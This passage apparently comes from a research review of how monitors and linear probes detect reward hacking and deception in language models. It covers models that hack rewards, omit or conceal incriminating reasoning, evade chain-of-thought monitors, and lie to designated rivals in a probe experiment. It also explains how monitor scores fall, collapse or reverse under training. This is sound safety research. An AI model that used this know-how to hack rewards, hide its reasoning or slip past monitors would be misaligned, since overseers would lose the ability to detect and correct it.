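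One monitor was a linear probe on the model's activations. The other two measured how early the model settled on its final answer, since a hard-coded answer is available from the start. They cut the reasoning short, had the model answer from that point, and checked how often that answer matched its eventual one. SCL (self-commitment latency) did this at five points in the reasoning, and Cut did it at only one, a quarter of the way through. Neither has a language model read the text and judge it.

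All three monitors first had to pass an offline test on 256 transcripts from a run trained without a monitor. Half of the transcripts showed cheating, and the other half passed the hidden tests. A fourth monitor, a language model that read the reasoning and the code, failed with an AUROC of 0.505, so Zhou and Tao dropped it. They then trained three models against each of the other monitors, changing only the random seed, and examined 128 final outputs from each model.

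| Monitor in the reward | AUROC in the offline test (95% interval) | Hacking share in each run | Score at the end of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 0.775 (0.658–0.893) | 95.3%, 96.9%, 96.1% | About 10⁻⁹ in every run |
| SCL | 0.751 (0.645–0.868) | 15.6%, 93.8%, 88.3% | Median 0 in every run; means 0.014 to 0.019 |
| Cut | 0.732 (0.628–0.850) | 93.0%, 13.3%, 9.4% | Median 0 in every run; mean 0.020 in the first run, 0.127 and 0.154 in the others |

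A single run without any monitor ended with a hacking share of 98.4%. Its median score, measured with SCL, was 1.

The probe failed because the experiment applied it in the wrong place. The offline test, which the probe passed, applied it at the end of the code, but the training program applied it after an added exchange in which the model vouched for its own truthfulness. The score there was close to zero from the first recorded step, before training could have lowered it. Training can't respond to a score that barely varies, so these runs were in effect unmonitored.

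SCL and Cut did affect training, but runs with the same median score of 0 had hacking shares ranging from 0.156 to 0.938 for SCL and from 0.094 to 0.930 for Cut. A developer who saw only the scores could not have told these runs apart. The hidden tests separated them, since 70% to 79% of the outputs that passed the visible test also passed the hidden tests in the three runs with little hacking, compared with at most 3.4% in the others.

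The design of the penalty partly explains this result. The penalty applied only to attempts that scored above the average for the same problem, so it always pushed scores lower, however low they already were. Zhou and Tao acknowledge that this makes a score near zero easy to reach. It doesn't explain why the same score occurred both when there was little hacking and when there was almost nothing but hacking.

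The three better runs still hacked in 9% to 16% of outputs. Training stopped at step 120, and one of the SCL runs had switched to almost constant hacking only at step 96, so others might have done the same with more training.

### An opposite ordering across three runs

Under Cut, the run with the most hacking had the lowest mean score, 0.020, while the two runs with little hacking had means of 0.127 and 0.154. Someone who treated a lower score as a sign of better behaviour would have chosen the model that hacked the most.

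The apparent reversal is in averages for whole models, whereas AUROC compares individual transcripts. A run's average is weak evidence of how the monitor ranks the transcripts inside it. In an invented run, 13% of outputs are hacks and the mean score is 0.13. If every hack scores 1 and every other output scores 0, the ranking is perfect. If every hack scores 0, while 15% of the other outputs score 1 and the rest score 0, the mean is still 0.13 but the AUROC is 0.425.

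Pooling the outputs of all three Cut runs might well produce an AUROC below 0.5, since most of the hacks would come from the run with the lowest scores. As with the pool of verbose and terse transcripts, this could happen even if Cut ranked each model's outputs correctly. An operator who monitors one trained model needs to know how well Cut ranks that model's outputs.

Three runs are also too few to establish even the ordering. If the scores were unrelated to behaviour, the run with the most hacking would still have the lowest mean one time in three. Zhou and Tao make a similar point about comparing SCL with Cut. Even if all three runs under one monitor had turned to hacking and none under the other, an exact test would give p = 0.1, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

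The monitor counts two answers as the same only if their text matches, apart from spacing. A short hard-coded answer is easier to reproduce exactly than a longer general program, so this rule should have raised the hacking run's score. The low score therefore probably reflects what the model learned, though it could differ in another three runs.

The small number of runs matters much less for the finding about equal scores. One run with a median score of 0 and a hacking share of 93% is enough to show that such a score doesn't guarantee good behaviour. Estimating how often such training goes wrong would take many more runs.

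### Alarms that stopped while the ranking survived

*Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI* (Ustaomeroglu and Qu, 2026) reports a clear threshold failure. The paper's main monitor reads a model's activations and scores every token for signs of cheating. Ustaomeroglu and Qu built it on GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, before that model had learned to cheat, using examples written by another model. On a later version that cheated often, the monitor distinguished cheating tokens from others with an AUROC of 0.995.

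They then trained the original model again on coding problems where cheating could earn reward, and added the monitor's score directly to the training loss. This is more forceful than subtracting the score from the reward, because it adjusts the model's weights in whatever direction lowers the score, whereas a reward penalty only makes low-scoring outputs more likely. They kept the monitor frozen.

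To test the monitor after 720 steps, Ustaomeroglu and Qu ran 553 older responses, 278 of which contained cheating, through the trained models. The monitor raises an alarm when at least 20 tokens score above 0.7, and it raised none. Three other monitors, each with its own three training runs, also raised none. Yet the main monitor still ranked cheating tokens above others with an AUROC of 0.992 to 0.993, almost the same as before.

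The penalty moved the scores below the threshold but left their order almost intact. A lower threshold might restore the alarms, though Ustaomeroglu and Qu haven't tested recalibration during training. The AUROC is for tokens, while the alarms are for whole responses. The AUROC was also measured on the same text as before training, so it shows how well the monitor detects familiar cheating in a changed model. The model's new cheating could look different. For the other three monitors, the missing alarms alone don't show whether the cause was a threshold failure or a collapse.

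Here too, the absence of alarms was a poor guide to behaviour, because the alarms stopped in every run regardless of how much the model cheated. Under the main monitor's penalty, cheating stayed low for about 300 steps and eventually returned in all three runs. Under a variant of the monitor, cheating stayed near zero in two runs but not in the third.

When Ustaomeroglu and Qu used the monitor's score to adjust the reward instead, cheating stayed near zero in all three runs, and the frozen monitor still flagged nearly all of the older cheating responses. A simple linear probe did about equally well. So using a monitor's score in the reward doesn't always ruin the monitor.

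Wong and colleagues had less success with a reward penalty. They trained Qwen3-4B on the coding task described earlier, without a chain of thought, so their monitors read its answers or its activations. Most runs still ended in hacking, whether the monitor was a probe or a language model. The probe also scored the same text lower when it read the trained model's activations than when it read the original model's, by an average of 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1.

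The two studies may differ because of how closely each monitor's training data matched the misbehaviour. Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained theirs on examples of the exploits the model could use, whereas the probe used by Wong and colleagues was trained on other kinds of data. When Wong and colleagues retrained the probe on hacking from their own coding task, it suppressed the behaviour much better. Even then, its scores dropped by 0.32 on new training runs, so the score can fall sharply while the model still behaves well.

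### Errors that training can exploit

A monitor's accuracy before training was a poor guide to how well it would work as a penalty. Wong and colleagues compared their real monitors with simulated ones, which took the true label, hacking or not, and randomly flipped it so that they were right 90%, 70% or 50% of the time. They repeated each setting with ten seeds. The simulated monitors with 90% and 70% accuracy suppressed hacking and preserved the model's ability to solve problems as well as or better than real monitors that had been equally or more accurate before training.

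The simulated errors don't depend on the text, so the model can't change its chance of being flagged by writing differently. A monitor simulated this way to be right 90% of the time has a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.1 throughout training, so the AUROC of its flag stays at 0.9 and can't fall to chance or below.

A real monitor's errors follow a pattern. Suppose it always flags nine out of ten kinds of cheating transcript and never flags the tenth. If all ten are equally common, its TPR is 0.9. But training rewards the tenth kind, and if every cheating transcript comes to resemble it, the TPR falls to 0. With the FPR still at 0.1, the flag's AUROC is then 0.45, which is below chance. A monitor with the same initial TPR and FPR but random errors would have looked identical in an offline test, but this training could not have pushed it below chance.

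Expected reward explains some of the results. As the earlier arithmetic showed, honest attempts have a higher expected reward than hacking under the simulated monitor with 90% accuracy. Under the one with 70% accuracy, the same calculation gives 1.4 for hacking and 0.65 for an honest attempt, so that monitor's relative success must have some other cause. The simulated monitors are only a benchmark, since building one requires already knowing which outputs are hacks.

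A penalty can fail even when the monitor is not misled. When Wong and colleagues made the penalty small or the monitor insensitive, the model learned to hack despite occasional penalties, without first becoming harder to detect. In such cases, the monitor may rank transcripts as well as it did before training.

Training a model against one monitor can also make other monitors less accurate. In three training runs against a large Qwen model acting as judge, that judge's accuracy fell by 43%. The accuracy of three other judges that played no part in the training fell by 30% to 34%, though with wide uncertainty (the 95% interval for the smallest loss runs from 12% to 48%). Replacing a compromised monitor with a different language model may therefore recover less accuracy than an operator hopes.

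None of these losses shows a reversal, even if accuracy falls below 50%, because accuracy depends on how common hacking is. If 90% of outputs are hacks and a monitor flags 20% of those and 5% of the rest, it is right only 27.5% of the time, but its flag has an AUROC of 0.575, which is above the chance level of 0.5.

### Accidental penalties in released models

Companies have accidentally given the graders that determine rewards access to models' chains of thought. OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* reports that this happened in some training runs for several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI has a policy against this because rewarding reasoning that looks aligned could teach a model to omit incriminating thoughts. The company found no clear reduction in monitorability but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure.

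*A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, mostly agrees with the investigation. The affected grader scored 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's training attempts, and giving the grader access to the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the rewards. The review also reports that three Anthropic models, Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, had their reasoning exposed in 8% of training episodes. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* warns that selecting against observed reward hacking might only push a model towards misbehaviour that is more likely to go undetected.

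The review's main reservation is about rare behaviour. If a model mentions a misaligned goal in 0.1% of the affected attempts and the grader marks down only those, training could teach the model to stop mentioning the goal without changing its average monitorability score. The review considers it unlikely, at perhaps 3%, that the training made these models suppress such statements. But a steady average can't rule this out, because the suppression would affect almost none of the transcripts.

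OpenAI also ran experiments in which various amounts of reinforcement learning failed to change certain properties of the reasoning, such as how confident it sounded. All but one of the experiments put more samples under pressure than any of the accidents did. Redwood Research finds this convincing for the properties OpenAI tested, but notes that training may change others at a different speed, including how often a model mentions misaligned goals. It asks for experiments on those properties.

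## Training on a flawed reward without looking at the reasoning

An agent's reasoning can become harder to monitor even when no monitor is used in training and the reward depends only on the final output. Yan and Hewitt showed this by training models on rewards that favoured something other than what the prompt asked for.

### Three tasks with a true and a flawed reward

Yan and Hewitt started with three open models: gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b from OpenAI, and Nemotron-3-Nano from Nvidia. For each task, they trained one copy of each model on a true reward that matched the stated task and another on a flawed reward. They repeated each run with three random seeds.

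| Task | What the prompt asks for | What the flawed reward favours |
|---|---|---|
| Length | An answer within a word limit | Exceeding the limit |
| Judging | A fair comparison of two responses that people rated equally good | Scoring the response from Google's Gemini far above the one from Anthropic's Claude |
| Coding | Code that passes every test | Passing some tests but failing at least one |

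Yan and Hewitt counted an output as a hack if it earned more under the flawed reward than under the true one. They checked behaviour by counting words, comparing scores and running tests, without relying on the reasoning. By the end of training, models trained on flawed rewards hacked in 87% of outputs on average, compared with 5% for control models trained on true rewards.

The monitor, GPT-5.6 Luna, read the request, the stated task and the reasoning, but not the output, and flagged only 18% of the hacks on average. In the length task, some answers were three times the limit, although the reasoning was mainly about staying within it. The judges' reasoning rarely discussed which company's model had written a response. In some coding runs, the reasoning shrank to phrases such as "Output code".

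The reasoning had no effect on the score, so the flawed reward gave the models no incentive to hide anything or to mention the hack. Their reasoning continued to follow the prompt while their outputs changed to earn the reward.

### Misses, collapse or reversal

We also need the monitor's false positive rate to tell whether its ranking reversed. Yan and Hewitt only plot the true positive and true negative rates for each model and task, but the g-mean² scores they print limit how far apart the true positive and false positive rates can be.

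One of their two scores is the plain product TPR × TNR. It treats every output from a flawed-reward model as positive and every output from a control model as negative. Call this score p. Since TPR − FPR equals TPR + TNR − 1, it is largest when one of the two rates is 1 and smallest when they are equal. Therefore

2√p − 1 ≤ TPR − FPR ≤ p

As before, a negative difference means the flag does worse than chance.

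| Task | Model | p | TPR − FPR | Type of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | gpt-oss-20b | 0.30 | 0.10 to 0.30 | Missed detections |
| Length | gpt-oss-120b | 0.34 | 0.17 to 0.34 | Missed detections |
| Length | Nemotron | 0.31 | 0.11 to 0.31 | Missed detections |
| Judging | gpt-oss-20b | 0.01 | −0.80 to 0.01 | Collapse, or possibly a reversal |
| Judging | gpt-oss-120b | 0.04 | −0.60 to 0.04 | Collapse, or possibly a reversal |
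| Judging | Nemotron | 0.02 | −0.72 to 0.02 | Collapse, or possibly a reversal |
| Coding | gpt-oss-20b | 0.26 | At most 0.26 on average | Differs between runs |
| Coding | gpt-oss-120b | 0.24 | At most 0.24 on average | Differs between runs |
| Coding | Nemotron | 0.01 | −0.80 to 0.01 | Collapse, or possibly a reversal |

In the length task, the monitor missed most hacks but still flagged the flawed-reward models more often than the controls. Its flags had an AUROC between 0.55 and 0.67.

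The judging results are harder to classify. A difference of −0.80 would require the monitor to flag 90% of the control model's outputs, which is implausible because Yan and Hewitt attribute most of the monitor's errors to missed hacks, but a small reversal is possible. For gpt-oss-20b, the flag does worse than chance if the false positive rate is above about 1%. At 5%, its AUROC would be 0.48. The judging test set has 111 questions, so 1% is about one flag per run if each question has one output. A difference this small would be hard to distinguish from chance, so "collapse" is the safer description.

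The coding runs varied widely around this average. For gpt-oss-20b, p has a mean of 0.26 and a standard deviation of 0.27 over three runs. At least one run must therefore have scored above 0.5, which implies an AUROC of at least 0.7, while another scored about 0.1 or less. The same is true of gpt-oss-120b. The monitor did well when the reasoning included a draft of the code and poorly when the reasoning shrank to a few words. Only the random seed differed between these runs.

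The coding scores also measure something slightly different from hacking, because p counts outputs as positive based on the reward the models trained on. Between 33% and 41% of the flawed-reward models' coding outputs were not hacks but still counted as positive.

### Information that the monitor did not use

Yan and Hewitt also tested whether the reasoning contained information about the hack. They had the original model, which had never trained on the task, write the final output using reasoning from a model trained on the flawed reward.

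In the length task, the original models then exceeded the word limit 85% to 93% of the time. Yan and Hewitt had set each limit so that only about one in ten of the model's own answers would exceed it. The reasoning evidently pointed towards a long answer, often by listing many topics to cover, even though it didn't mention breaking the limit.

In the judging task, the original models favoured Gemini 75% to 93% of the time. The reasoning often ended with the preference scores, which the original models copied. A rule that flagged lopsided scores could have caught many of the biased judges, because the control models had learned to score both responses equally. The monitor wasn't told that people had rated the responses equally, and preferring one response is normal in a single comparison, so it could read the verdict but had no good way to recognise it as misbehaviour. Anwar and colleagues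 call this elicitation error, and it means that lost information doesn't fully explain the collapse in the judging task. Lost information is a bigger problem when the reasoning says only "Output code", which leaves a monitor with almost nothing to use.

GPT-4.1 mini, a weaker monitor, read the same text and scored 0.01 to 0.05 in the length task, compared with at least 0.30 for GPT-5.6 Luna. In the judging task, GPT-5.6 Luna detected no more hacks than GPT-4.1 mini. A better monitor can recover information from long lists of topics, but it still needs criteria for identifying a biased judgement.

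The monitor can miss the hack even when the hack doesn't contradict the prompt. When Yan and Hewitt removed the word limit from the prompt, p fell to 0.14 for gpt-oss-20b and 0.05 for Nemotron. It rose to 0.51 for gpt-oss-120b, whose reasoning listed more topics. The true negative rates stayed close to 1 for all three models, so the low scores again came from missed detections.

### Reward description training

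Yan and Hewitt's remedy, reward description training, makes a model state in its reasoning what the reward favours. The developer does not need to know in advance that the reward is flawed. First, the developer trains a model as usual and saves some of its outputs with their rewards. Another language model compares the outputs and rewards and proposes eight descriptions of what the reward seems to favour. The developer keeps the description that most increases the original model's reward when added to the prompt.

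Training then starts again from the original model. The model generates half of its attempts at each problem with the description in the prompt and half without it. The update treats them all as responses to the ordinary prompt, so the model learns to state the objective even without the description. After this training, one coding model wrote "We need to produce buggy solution".

The average detection rate rose from 18% to 85%, and the score p rose from 0.17 to 0.59. Yan and Hewitt's other score, the intervention version of g-mean², rose from 0.13 to 0.37. Flagging a flawed-reward model's outputs that are not hacks lowers this version of g-mean² but raises p.

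Much of the difference between these gains comes from the coding task. If a model writes that it will produce buggy code and the code then fails every test, Yan and Hewitt do not count the output as a hack, because the flawed reward required at least one test to pass. The monitor correctly flags the attempt, but its score drops because the flag counts as a false alarm. For Nemotron on coding, p rose from 0.01 to 0.97, while the intervention score rose only from 0.00 to 0.15.

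The remedy also caused false alarms, mostly in the judging task, where the true reward favoured equal scores regardless of response quality. When a control model repeated a description of that rule, its reasoning looked suspicious even though it was following the correct reward. After the remedy, p was 0.22, 0.44 and 0.15 for the three judges, so the AUROC of the flag was at most 0.61, 0.72 and 0.58. For at least two of the judges, the monitor still separated the classes poorly, now because of false alarms rather than missed hacks. A remedy that changes how honest models write can therefore contribute to a reversal by causing false alarms.

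Reward description training makes hacking easier to see but does not necessarily stop it. The average hack rate fell only from 87% to 79%, and most of that drop came from one model in the length task.

### A model trained to control its reasoning

Training can also affect monitoring by giving a model more control over what it writes in its reasoning. In *Controllable Chains of Thought Can Reveal Less, Even Without Evasion Training*, Yong, Arnav and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned gpt-oss-20b on 15,000 mathematics problems. For each problem, another model had rewritten the original reasoning in the voice of a character, such as a "patiently skeptical Sherlock Holmes". None of the examples involved misbehaviour or hiding anything from a monitor.

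The training made the model better at following other instructions about its reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. Yong and colleagues then asked it to complete a main task and a side task at the same time. The monitor had information only about the main task and checked the reasoning for signs of another objective. The researchers set the monitor's threshold separately for each model so that it wrongly flagged 5% of runs with no side task, then counted how many successful side tasks it detected.

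The table gives their average g-mean² and estimates what it implies if the false positive rate stayed at 5%.

| Model and instruction | g-mean² | Approximate detection rate | Approximate AUROC of the flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.94 | 99% | 0.97 |
| Trained model, not told to hide the side task | 0.68 | 72% | 0.83 |
| Trained model, told to hide it | 0.22 | 23% | 0.59 |

These are missed detections rather than reversals. At a g-mean² of 0.22, the false positive rate would have to exceed about 33% for the flag to do worse than chance. The new thresholds also make a general shift in scores an unlikely cause of the decline. The trained model wrote shorter reasoning, but the gap remained when Yong and colleagues compared reasoning of similar lengths.

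In the middle row, the trained model often completed the side task without mentioning it. This was not necessarily an attempt to deceive, because the prompt openly requested both tasks. The omission is a class-dependent change, since it affects only the runs with a side task, but at a false positive rate of 5% it could not lower the flag's AUROC below 0.475.

Yong and colleagues also tested whether the reasoning revealed the influence of hints, user opinions or remembered advice. When they told the trained model to hide that influence, g-mean² often fell nearly to zero. As in the judging task above, a score this low could mean either a collapse or a slight reversal.

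Concealment was harder when the side task required written reasoning. With no instruction to hide anything, the trained model scored 0.16 below the original on physics problems it could solve without reasoning, but only 0.07 below on those that needed it. A version based on Kimi-K2.6, a larger model, worked through tasks with many steps, and its longer runs were also easier to monitor. Asking the monitor to reason more helped very little, raising one score from 0.53 to 0.56.

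Better control over reasoning can also improve monitoring. When Yong and colleagues asked the trained model to state what had influenced its answers, its score returned to about the original model's level on one set of science questions and rose above it on another test. But they warn that such prompts may not work on a model that is trying to evade its monitor.

### Changes during ordinary training

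OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a similar increase in a released model's control over its reasoning. When the reasoning was 750 to 1,250 tokens long, GPT-6 Astra followed instructions about what to write in it 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The increase came largely during reinforcement learning, although OpenAI is fairly confident that it did no significant direct grading of the reasoning. The company had not identified the cause. Its later study of the model lifecycle found that both reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase this control.

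Astra's reasoning was also harder to monitor than Sol's when nobody asked it to conceal anything, mostly because it was shorter and sometimes empty or nearly empty. On health questions that included a patient's opinion, even Astra's longer reasoning was harder to monitor. The opinion changed Astra's answers, but the reasoning appeared to justify them independently of the opinion.

On one set of coding tasks, two models showed different problems that could together make a monitor perform worse than chance. Some of Sol's honest reasoning looked suspicious because it included hacks that Sol had tried and then undone. Astra often described real workarounds as ordinary code organisation. If an evaluator pooled Sol's honest runs with Astra's hacks, a monitor might rank the hacks as less suspicious than the honest runs. OpenAI does not report such a test, and the two problems appeared at different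 reasoning lengths.

Training a model to be brief can have a similar effect. *Monitorability Is Trainable* describes rewarding GPT-OSS-120B for reaching correct answers with less reasoning. Another language model rated how completely and clearly the reasoning explained the answer. On difficult science questions, the average rating fell from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4 after 200 training steps. Further training rewarded reasoning that made the model's own answer more predictable. This recovered 56% of the lost rating while keeping 80% of the reduction in length, without using a monitor or any examples of misbehaviour. These ratings can show that reasoning has become less informative, but not that a monitor's ranking has reversed.

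Training without a monitor does not always make reasoning less useful. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* describes reinforcement learning with automatically checkable rewards as able to align reasoning spontaneously.

Zhou and Tao describe work by Mitrani Hadida and colleagues (2026), who found that supervising only a model's outputs can teach it to conceal information in its reasoning, and that the concealment carries over to new tasks. The same network writes both the reasoning and the output, so training that changes one can also change the other. Keeping graders away from the reasoning therefore removes the direct pressure on it but not every indirect effect. The resulting concealment could lead to missed detections or a collapse.

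### Prompted hacks and learned hacks

These results show that testing a monitor only on hacks that researchers produced by prompting is risky, because the reasoning behind those hacks often repeats the prompt's cue. When a model has learned a hack in training, its reasoning may discuss only the legitimate task.

According to Zhou and Tao, Li and colleagues (2026) found that monitors trained on prompted hacks may miss hacks that models learn through reinforcement learning. Such a monitor may have learned to look for a cue that recurs in the prompted hacks. If the learned hacks lack that cue, its detection rate falls towards the rate at which it flags honest work.

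A test set that mixes prompted and learned hacks can hide a monitor's poor performance on the learned ones. Suppose the set contains four prompted hacks for every learned one, and the monitor catches 90% of the prompted hacks but only 18% of the learned ones. Its overall detection rate is about 76%, even though it misses most of the learned hacks, the kind a developer would face after a training run went wrong.

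*RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) combined 11 public datasets of reward hacking and recorded whether each hack was deliberately elicited or arose without an explicit instruction. Its main experiments compared data sources rather than these two kinds of hack. The share of hacks caught by four of the monitors was 25 to 28 percentage points lower in METR's MALT transcripts and a similar collection, TRACE, than in the other sources. These monitors' AUROCs were 8 to 12 points lower but still well above chance.

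The comparison doesn't show how much of the decline came from the way the hacks arose. Quan and colleagues point out that the sources also differ in tasks, transcript lengths and labelling methods. A cleaner test would run the same frozen monitor on prompted and learned hacks of the same tasks, with honest runs from the same models to measure false alarms.

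## Detectors that learned a stand-in for deception

As the experiment with coloured digits showed, a detector that has learned the wrong cue ranks cases backwards when the cue's correlation with the label reverses. The clearest published examples come from probes, which read a model's activations instead of its text.

### How a linear probe works

As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a list of numbers for every token. In Gemma-2-9B, an open Google model, each list has 3,584 entries. A linear probe multiplies each entry by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

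score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

To find the weights, researchers label some examples, such as true and false statements, and usually run logistic regression, which fits weights to give one class high scores and the other low ones. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) compares this with a simpler method that subtracts the average activations of one class from those of the other. Either way, the weights define a direction in the space of activations, and the score measures how far an example lies along it.

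A probe takes much less compute to run than a second language model. But researchers fit it using only activations and labels, so it can learn any direction that separates the labelled examples, even one that doesn't track what they meant to detect.

The sycophancy probes in the same study could have scored well by detecting agreement instead of sycophancy. They were trained on replies to a professor who had stated a belief. Sycophantic replies agreed with a false belief, while candid replies told the truth. But 29% of the candid replies also agreed with the professor, because the belief was true. A rule that flagged every agreement would therefore catch all the sycophantic replies and wrongly flag 29% of the candid ones, for an AUROC of about 0.855. The best probe scored 0.879 when the subject changed to arithmetic. If that test had a similar mix of replies, most of the probe's success could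 come from detecting agreement, a possibility Bajwa and Poesio acknowledge they did not check. On familiar subjects it scored 0.976, which is more than agreement alone could explain.

### A secret bit, an ally and a rival

Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, built a game in which a stand-in fits the training data perfectly. The system prompt tells the model a secret bit, for example an access flag set to 1. A user then claims to be an ally or a rival and asks for the bit. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. The model replies with a letter, and each prompt assigns random letters to 0 and 1, so no letter always means the same answer.

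| | An ally asks | A rival asks |
|---|---|---|
| Secret bit | 1 | 1 |
| Prescribed answer | 1 | 0 |
| Letter to write, if K means 1 and L means 0 | K | L |

Some models learned the game through reinforcement learning, which rewarded truthful answers to allies and false answers to rivals. Others were instructed to deceive rivals.

The probe has to predict whether the secret bit is 1 or 0 from the activations just before the model answers. If it could do this reliably, an operator could detect lies by comparing its prediction with the model's answer.

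Suppose a developer has examples of the model answering honestly but none of it deceiving anyone, and so fits the probe only on ally trials. In these trials, the secret bit always matches the prescribed answer. The labels are therefore the same whether the developer wants the probe to learn the truth or the prescribed answer, so the data can't show which one it has learned. Jayabahu calls this complete agreement between labels "perfect aliasing".

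On rival trials, the two labels are opposites. Let S₁ be the probe's score on a random rival trial with a bit of 1, and S₀ its score on a random rival trial with a bit of 0. As a detector of the truth, the probe has

AUROC(truth) = P(S₁ > S₀) + ½ P(S₁ = S₀)

The prescribed answer to a rival is the opposite of the secret bit, so a detector of the prescribed answer should give the higher score to the trial with a bit of 0:

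AUROC(prescribed answer) = P(S₀ > S₁) + ½ P(S₁ = S₀)

Either one score is higher or the two are equal, so adding the lines gives

AUROC(truth) + AUROC(prescribed answer) = 1

A probe that scores 0.006 as a truth detector therefore scores 0.994 as a detector of the prescribed answer. The labels alone guarantee that the two scores sum to 1 for every model and layer, but which score is high depends on the direction the fitting procedure finds.

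### Near-zero scores, and the exceptions

Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B with reinforcement learning three times, using different random seeds. After training, the model lied to rivals on every trial tested. At its final layer, the probes fitted on ally trials scored 0.000, 0.010 and 0.006 on rival trials. Probes fitted on both ally and rival trials, with the true bit as the label, scored 1.000 for all three seeds.

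Each test used about 150 rival trials. If these were split evenly between the two bit values, the score of a probe with no information would have a standard error of about 0.047. A score of 0.006 is more than ten standard errors below chance, which makes it a clear reversal.

| Model and how it came to deceive | Rivals told a falsehood | AUROC, probe fitted on ally trials | AUROC, probe fitted on both |
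|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, rewarded (three seeds) | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Gemma-2-9B, rewarded (two other training recipes) | 100% | 0.000 in both | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, rewarded | 100% | 0.056 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, rewarded | 99.6% | 0.023 | 1.000 |
| Gemma-2-9B, rewarded in a version without letter codes | 93.7% | 0.165 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, instructed | 93.7% | 0.019 | 1.000 |
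| Gemma-2-9B, instructed | 79.7% | 0.015 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, rewarded, constant answer to rivals | 46.5% | 0.815 | 1.000 |
| Mistral-7B, rewarded, constant answer to rivals | 53.5% | 0.969 | 1.000 |

The last two models did not learn to deceive rivals reliably. Each gave rivals the same bit every time, which was false about half the time. The probes fitted on allies stayed well above chance for these models, even though the prescribed answer was still the opposite of the truth. A probe that read only the model's upcoming answer would have scored about 0.5, because that answer never varied, so these probes must have picked up something about the secret bit itself.

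How often a model lies doesn't reliably predict whether its probe will reverse. In the version without letter codes, an instructed Mistral-7B lied to rivals on every trial, yet its ally-fitted probe didn't reverse, scoring 0.970. That model told allies the truth only 53% of the time, so it wasn't following the rules of the game. Among the recorded models that told allies the truth at least 98% of the time and lied to rivals at least 99% of the time, every ally-fitted probe reversed, scoring 0.056 or less at the final layer.

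The reversal also depends on which layer the probe reads. In one of the Gemma runs, the ally-fitted probe ranked rival trials correctly in earlier layers, but its score fell to 0.354 at layer 26 of 42 and to 0.008 one layer later. The model prepares its answer in the late layers, which may be why a probe there is more likely to pick up the answer than the fact. But in a simpler version of the game, removing the direction that distinguishes the two answer symbols hardly changed the result, so the probe can't simply be reading the next symbol.

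### One set of trials, two probes

Refitting a probe can alone produce an apparent reversal. Jayabahu tested Llama-3.1-8B with 15 differently worded instructions to deceive rivals, leaving the model's weights unchanged. For each of 14 wordings, Jayabahu compared a probe refitted on that wording's ally trials with a frozen probe fitted on the fifteenth wording's ally trials.

The refitted probes scored between 0.080 and 1.000 on rival trials, while the frozen probe scored between 0.875 and 1.000. The gap was largest for a wording with instructions to lie to every rival. On the same trials, the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the frozen probe scored 0.986, although both classified every held-out ally trial correctly.

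The frozen probe could still recover the truth from the model's activations under the stricter wording. The refitted probes' results suggested that this wording had made the model conceal the truth, but both kinds of probe used the same activations, so the difference between their scores came from the probes. Testing both on more ally trials would not have revealed the problem.

The model's behaviour did not explain the low score either. Under another wording, the model lied to rivals almost as often (80.3% of the time, compared with 80.5%), and the refitted probe scored 0.998.

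### Hidden, lost or misread

A truth probe can score 0.006, far below the chance level of 0.5, only if the activations still distinguish the two values of the bit. The probe fitted on both contexts can recover the bit without reversing its scores for rivals. A below-chance score therefore doesn't show that a model has stopped representing what it knows or has learned to hide it.

In four models trained by reinforcement learning, the directions of the first and second probes were between 54 and 58 degrees apart at the final layer. The second probe is therefore not the first with its sign flipped, which would put the two 180 degrees apart. A flipped probe would also rank rival trials correctly but ally trials backwards.

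Jayabahu's initial evidence of hiding did not recur in eight pairs from other model families, where both members played the game perfectly and both had ally-fitted scores of 0.000. The evidence came from a Llama model trained by reinforcement learning, which scored 0.000, while the same model instructed to deceive scored at least 0.985. This gap suggested that training had taught concealment and instruction had not, but the instructed model lied to rivals only 73.5% of the time and sometimes misinformed allies.

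In three Llama training runs, the final-layer score stayed at 1.000 until the model was lying to rivals at least 90% of the time, then fell abruptly to zero or close to it. Probes in the middle layers could still recover the bit at every saved checkpoint, with scores of 0.86 to 1.000. Someone who saw only the final layer might have concluded that the model stopped representing the truth late in training.

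### What the game leaves open

The model always answers with a single token, so the experiment can't show whether the same thing happens in long responses. The better probe also had 700 training examples, about twice as many as the ally-fitted probe, and they included labelled lies. Jayabahu did not compare probes trained on equal amounts of data, so the result shows that the bit was recoverable but not how much of the improvement came from separating the two labels. A developer whose model has never been caught deceiving anyone may have no labelled lies to train a probe on.

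The most important limit is that the prompt states the secret bit. A probe could score 1.000 by finding a copy of that text in the activations, which would be weak evidence of what the model believes. Jayabahu therefore wrote prompts from which the model had to work out the bit, for example by comparing the lengths of two queues. In an instructed Gemma model, a probe fitted on both contexts was at chance up to layer 16 and then rose to 1.000, whereas it could read a stated bit by layer 4. This is evidence against simple copying, but that model lied to rivals only about half the time, and three attempts to train a reliable deceiver on the harder task failed.

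The queue task also produced a reversal in which the stand-in was known. When every training prompt used the rule "the bit is 1 if the first queue is longer", a probe could succeed by detecting which queue was longer and ignoring the rule. On prompts with the opposite rule, this probe scored 0.000 at two of the layers tested. A new probe fitted on those prompts scored 1.000 at the same layers.

Even probes fitted on both ally and rival contexts can reverse when the task changes. One such probe, fitted on prompts that stated the bit, scored as low as 0.282 when Gemma had to work the bit out. Fitting on both contexts ruled out one stand-in but did not guarantee that the probe measured truth in general.

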